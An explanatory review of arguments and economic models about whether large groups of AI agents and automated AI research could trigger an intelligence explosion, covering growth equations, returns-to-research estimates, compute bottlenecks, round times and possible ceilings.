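People run into some of the same problems. The effect that Bertalanič and Fortuna study is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who in 1913 published measurements of men pulling on ropes. Eight men pulled only about four times as hard as one. Later experiments found that people pull less hard when they think others are helping, which copies of a program need not do.

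Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams mostly developed existing ideas, while small teams more often produced work that took a field in a new direction. The difference remained when the same people moved between large and small teams. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that adding people helps more with developing good ideas than with finding them.

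Large organisations can still do things that small groups can't. NASA's Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and no team of ten could have built the rockets, however long it had. Apollo's managers could divide the work into thousands of parts with clear requirements, and engineers could test each part.

### Could numbers alone be enough?

Genewein and colleagues think that enough human-level AIs could amount to a superintelligence even if no individual AI were smarter than a person. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would reach that level. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a group of 10,000 agents could grow to a billion in five years while using the same share of computing power.

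Such a group could also avoid some of the limits of human institutions. Companies need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AI chief executive could, in effect, talk to every employee. New members would start with all the organisation's knowledge, and none would retire.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* makes a more immediate case for large groups. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them messaging tools. Experiments with models that never learned to cooperate may therefore underestimate what large groups can do, just as tests of people who had never worked together would underestimate a good company. The article also warns that such groups may be prone to groupthink.

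In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues from existing experiments that extra agents help finish many problems sooner but do much less to make harder problems solvable. He extrapolates the measured trends to a billion agents and finds gains orders of magnitude below those assumed in models of rapid AI progress. He accepts that there is little data and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result.

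The experiments support Naam's argument for groups of identical present-day agents, but they rarely involve more than 100 agents, and a curve fitted to so few is weak evidence about a billion. The Navier–Stokes result shows that 10,000 agents can solve a problem that a whole field had failed to solve, but there was no smaller team for comparison, so we can't tell how much the number of agents mattered.

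Copies of an AI could plausibly outperform human institutions at mathematics and software through numbers alone, because they can work on separate parts and a computer can check the results. Medicine would benefit less evenly. A billion copies could look for treatments for every known disease at once, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years.

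## Whether AI that improves AI can remove the limits

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that machines would eventually take over the work of improving machines. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed everyone at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

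The argument gives a reason to expect repeated improvements but no estimate of their size. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out that if each generation of machines adds only half as much intelligence as the one before, the total never more than doubles. The size of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### How much AI research machines do now

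*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that companies have published about their own research and development (R&D). At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. From March to August 2026, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. An automated system has also written a research paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

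Automating 26% of the work frees staff to do the rest. If research needs every kind of task in a fixed proportion, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. At 99% automation the limit would be a factor of 100, so most of the speed-up would come only when nearly all the work is automated.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise effective research effort by more than about 15%. At that rate, the gain of around 28 points by the best models over two years would have multiplied research effort by about 50, far more than any speed-up that experiments have found. The paper's own rough calculation also puts the current effect below the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but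 they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

### The growth equation

The standard model of this feedback is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A measures how good AI is at research, dA/dt is the speed at which A increases, and k is a constant. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity on a definite date.

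Small differences in r matter enormously. The table shows how long a billionfold increase would take if the first doubling took one year.

| r | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76,000 years |
| 0.9 | 97 years |
| 1 | 30 years |
| 1.1 | 13 years |
| 2 | 2 years |

Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

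L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The two exponents stand for two obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they have already used some easy ones, such as removing duplicate text from training data. If β is 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it at half the original percentage rate.

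With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. But if AI does the research and A measures its efficiency, a fixed amount of computing power C can run C × A researchers. Putting that in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.5 makes r 1.1 and a β of 0.7 makes it 0.9. In the table, that is the difference between 13 years and 97.

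A is efficiency here, so a billionfold increase in A means a billion times as much AI labour from the same chips. Ord calls this a labour explosion and notes that he has not modelled a true intelligence explosion. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

In the model, enough researchers can make up for any lack of talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

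### Estimating the returns to research

Past data can't give λ and β separately, but they can give the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases as r. (Many papers call this ratio r as well.) When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily,

λ/β = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the staff of leading AI companies by a factor of about 2.4, which means efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort.

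The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency figure. With the same growth in staff, the rate of 2.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found would give a ratio of 0.86, and AI progress would fade. The rate of ten times a year that Anson Ho guessed would give a ratio of 2.7, and progress would accelerate sharply.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) apply the method to different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues applied it to computer chess in 2024.

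| Source | Field | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that work of this kind has relied on flawed data and models.

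Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. More efficient AI means more copies, but copies can't do tasks that AI hasn't mastered. Tadepalli estimates the speed from METR's time horizons and task lengths, which suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. At that rate AI takes over tasks about 3.5 times as fast as necessary, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2 times, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

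Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain number from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that good ideas become harder to find and that growth of this kind would soon slow. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained growth towards infinity a strong assumption.

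The chip figures also support the other side. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. Returns diminished, but by this measure they stayed well above the level at which feedback would fade. However, the comparison leaves out the rapidly rising cost of chip factories, so it overstates how much the researchers contributed.

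Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer with the growth equation. Even if efficiency grew explosively, ability might rise only in proportion to the logarithm of efficiency, as many test scores do.

### Computing power for experiments

Erdil and others argue that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing population of AI researchers could end up waiting to use them.

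How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important, and the number of researchers grows a millionfold while computing power stays the same. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), research output only doubles. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), output rises about 250,000-fold.

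The evidence doesn't settle whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used company data to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. Their results range from easily to not at all, depending on how one models experiments. Chan and colleagues explain that the available data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but might if small experiments remain informative.

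Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from experiments on small ones, and better methods could extend the range of these predictions. In *TasteVal*, the best model matched top experts with less than half the chip time, which shows that better judgment can partly replace computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add that better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

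However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grow with scale. If that is generally true, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would miss many of these gains, and small tests might not identify the methods that work best in large models.

### Other things research needs

Training data could run short as well as computing power, and Chan and colleagues expect this to hold back some fields more than others. An agent doing AI research can test its changes quickly, while biology depends more on slow and expensive measurements. AI could therefore become much better at AI research without improving as much at medicine.

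*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software together with the rest of the economy. In the model, advances in one field make research in others more productive, and the extra economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, so the result depends on a rate of automation that nobody has yet observed outside software.

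Large numbers of researchers also have to work together. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI became as good as human experts and cost the same to run as it does today, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Jones's equation assumes that each doubling of this workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large it is.

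Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one change before they know what to try next. A good simulator of the factory would let them test more changes at once. Trammell concludes that methods for dividing up research must improve as the number of researchers grows. The explosion is slower if these methods lag somewhat behind, and if they lag far behind, automation raises the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

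Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching from human to AI researchers, because AI researchers should be easier to coordinate. This would raise the limit on useful teamwork but not remove it.

### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Developers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord's analysis, published in August 2026, shows that improving in rounds makes infinite growth much harder to achieve.

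If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite no matter how quickly the improvements grow. For A to reach infinity by a fixed date, infinitely many rounds would have to finish before then, so the time per round would have to approach zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. For example, rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would take two years in total, whereas the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

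Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave in 1985. Suppose AI systems need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point their speed would be infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take nearly four years in total, and each later one takes a month. Speed never becomes infinite, but unless something else stops the growth, it passes a billion times the original after about six years. With a minimum of three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, reaching that point takes a little over ten years.

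Eth and Davidson reply that training runs should get shorter as algorithms improve. Ord accepts that AI could make many rounds of improvement much shorter but doubts that it could cut their length to almost nothing. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades.

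Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential and then level off. Even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### How much room software has

How far AI could improve AI depends on how inefficient today's software is. Davidson and Houlden guessed that once AI can fully automate AI research, software efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which means the same chips would do between a million and ten quadrillion times as much AI work. A billionfold gain is towards the lower end of that range.

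This range is an estimate, not a measurement. It comes partly from asking various people how AI could become more efficient than the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the answers. In a comment on the work, Davidson called the estimates especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations assumed. That makes very large explosions more likely than the simulations suggest, and should do the same for very small ones.

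*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers two feedback loops besides better software, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. These loops could allow progress to continue past the limits of software, but they are slower because they require building factories and power stations.

### Ceilings

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an intelligence explosion could stop:

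- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game and couldn't predict everything in a chaotic world.
- Resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching others would take a very long time.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other program running on the same computer.
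- Training data. A system can't easily learn skills that its data barely cover, especially skills that people find hard to put into words.
- Early stalling. The first AI in the process may have weaknesses that stop it from getting anywhere near the other limits, or its successors may become too complicated to improve.

An intelligence explosion would stop at the lowest of these ceilings that it couldn't get past, though people often assume it would continue to the highest. An AI might be extremely good at making neural networks more efficient and still lack the data or the insight to invent a replacement for them. It might design a better kind of computer and then wait years for a factory. Two explosions starting from different systems could also end at different levels.

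Strong feedback brings a system to its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. Suppose two AIs start at the same level. One has an r of 2 and a ceiling of a thousand times that level. The other has an r of 0.9 and no ceiling below a billion times that level. If each takes a year to double for the first time, the AI with the higher r gets very close to its ceiling within two years and stops there. The other never grows explosively, but it overtakes the first after about 14 years.
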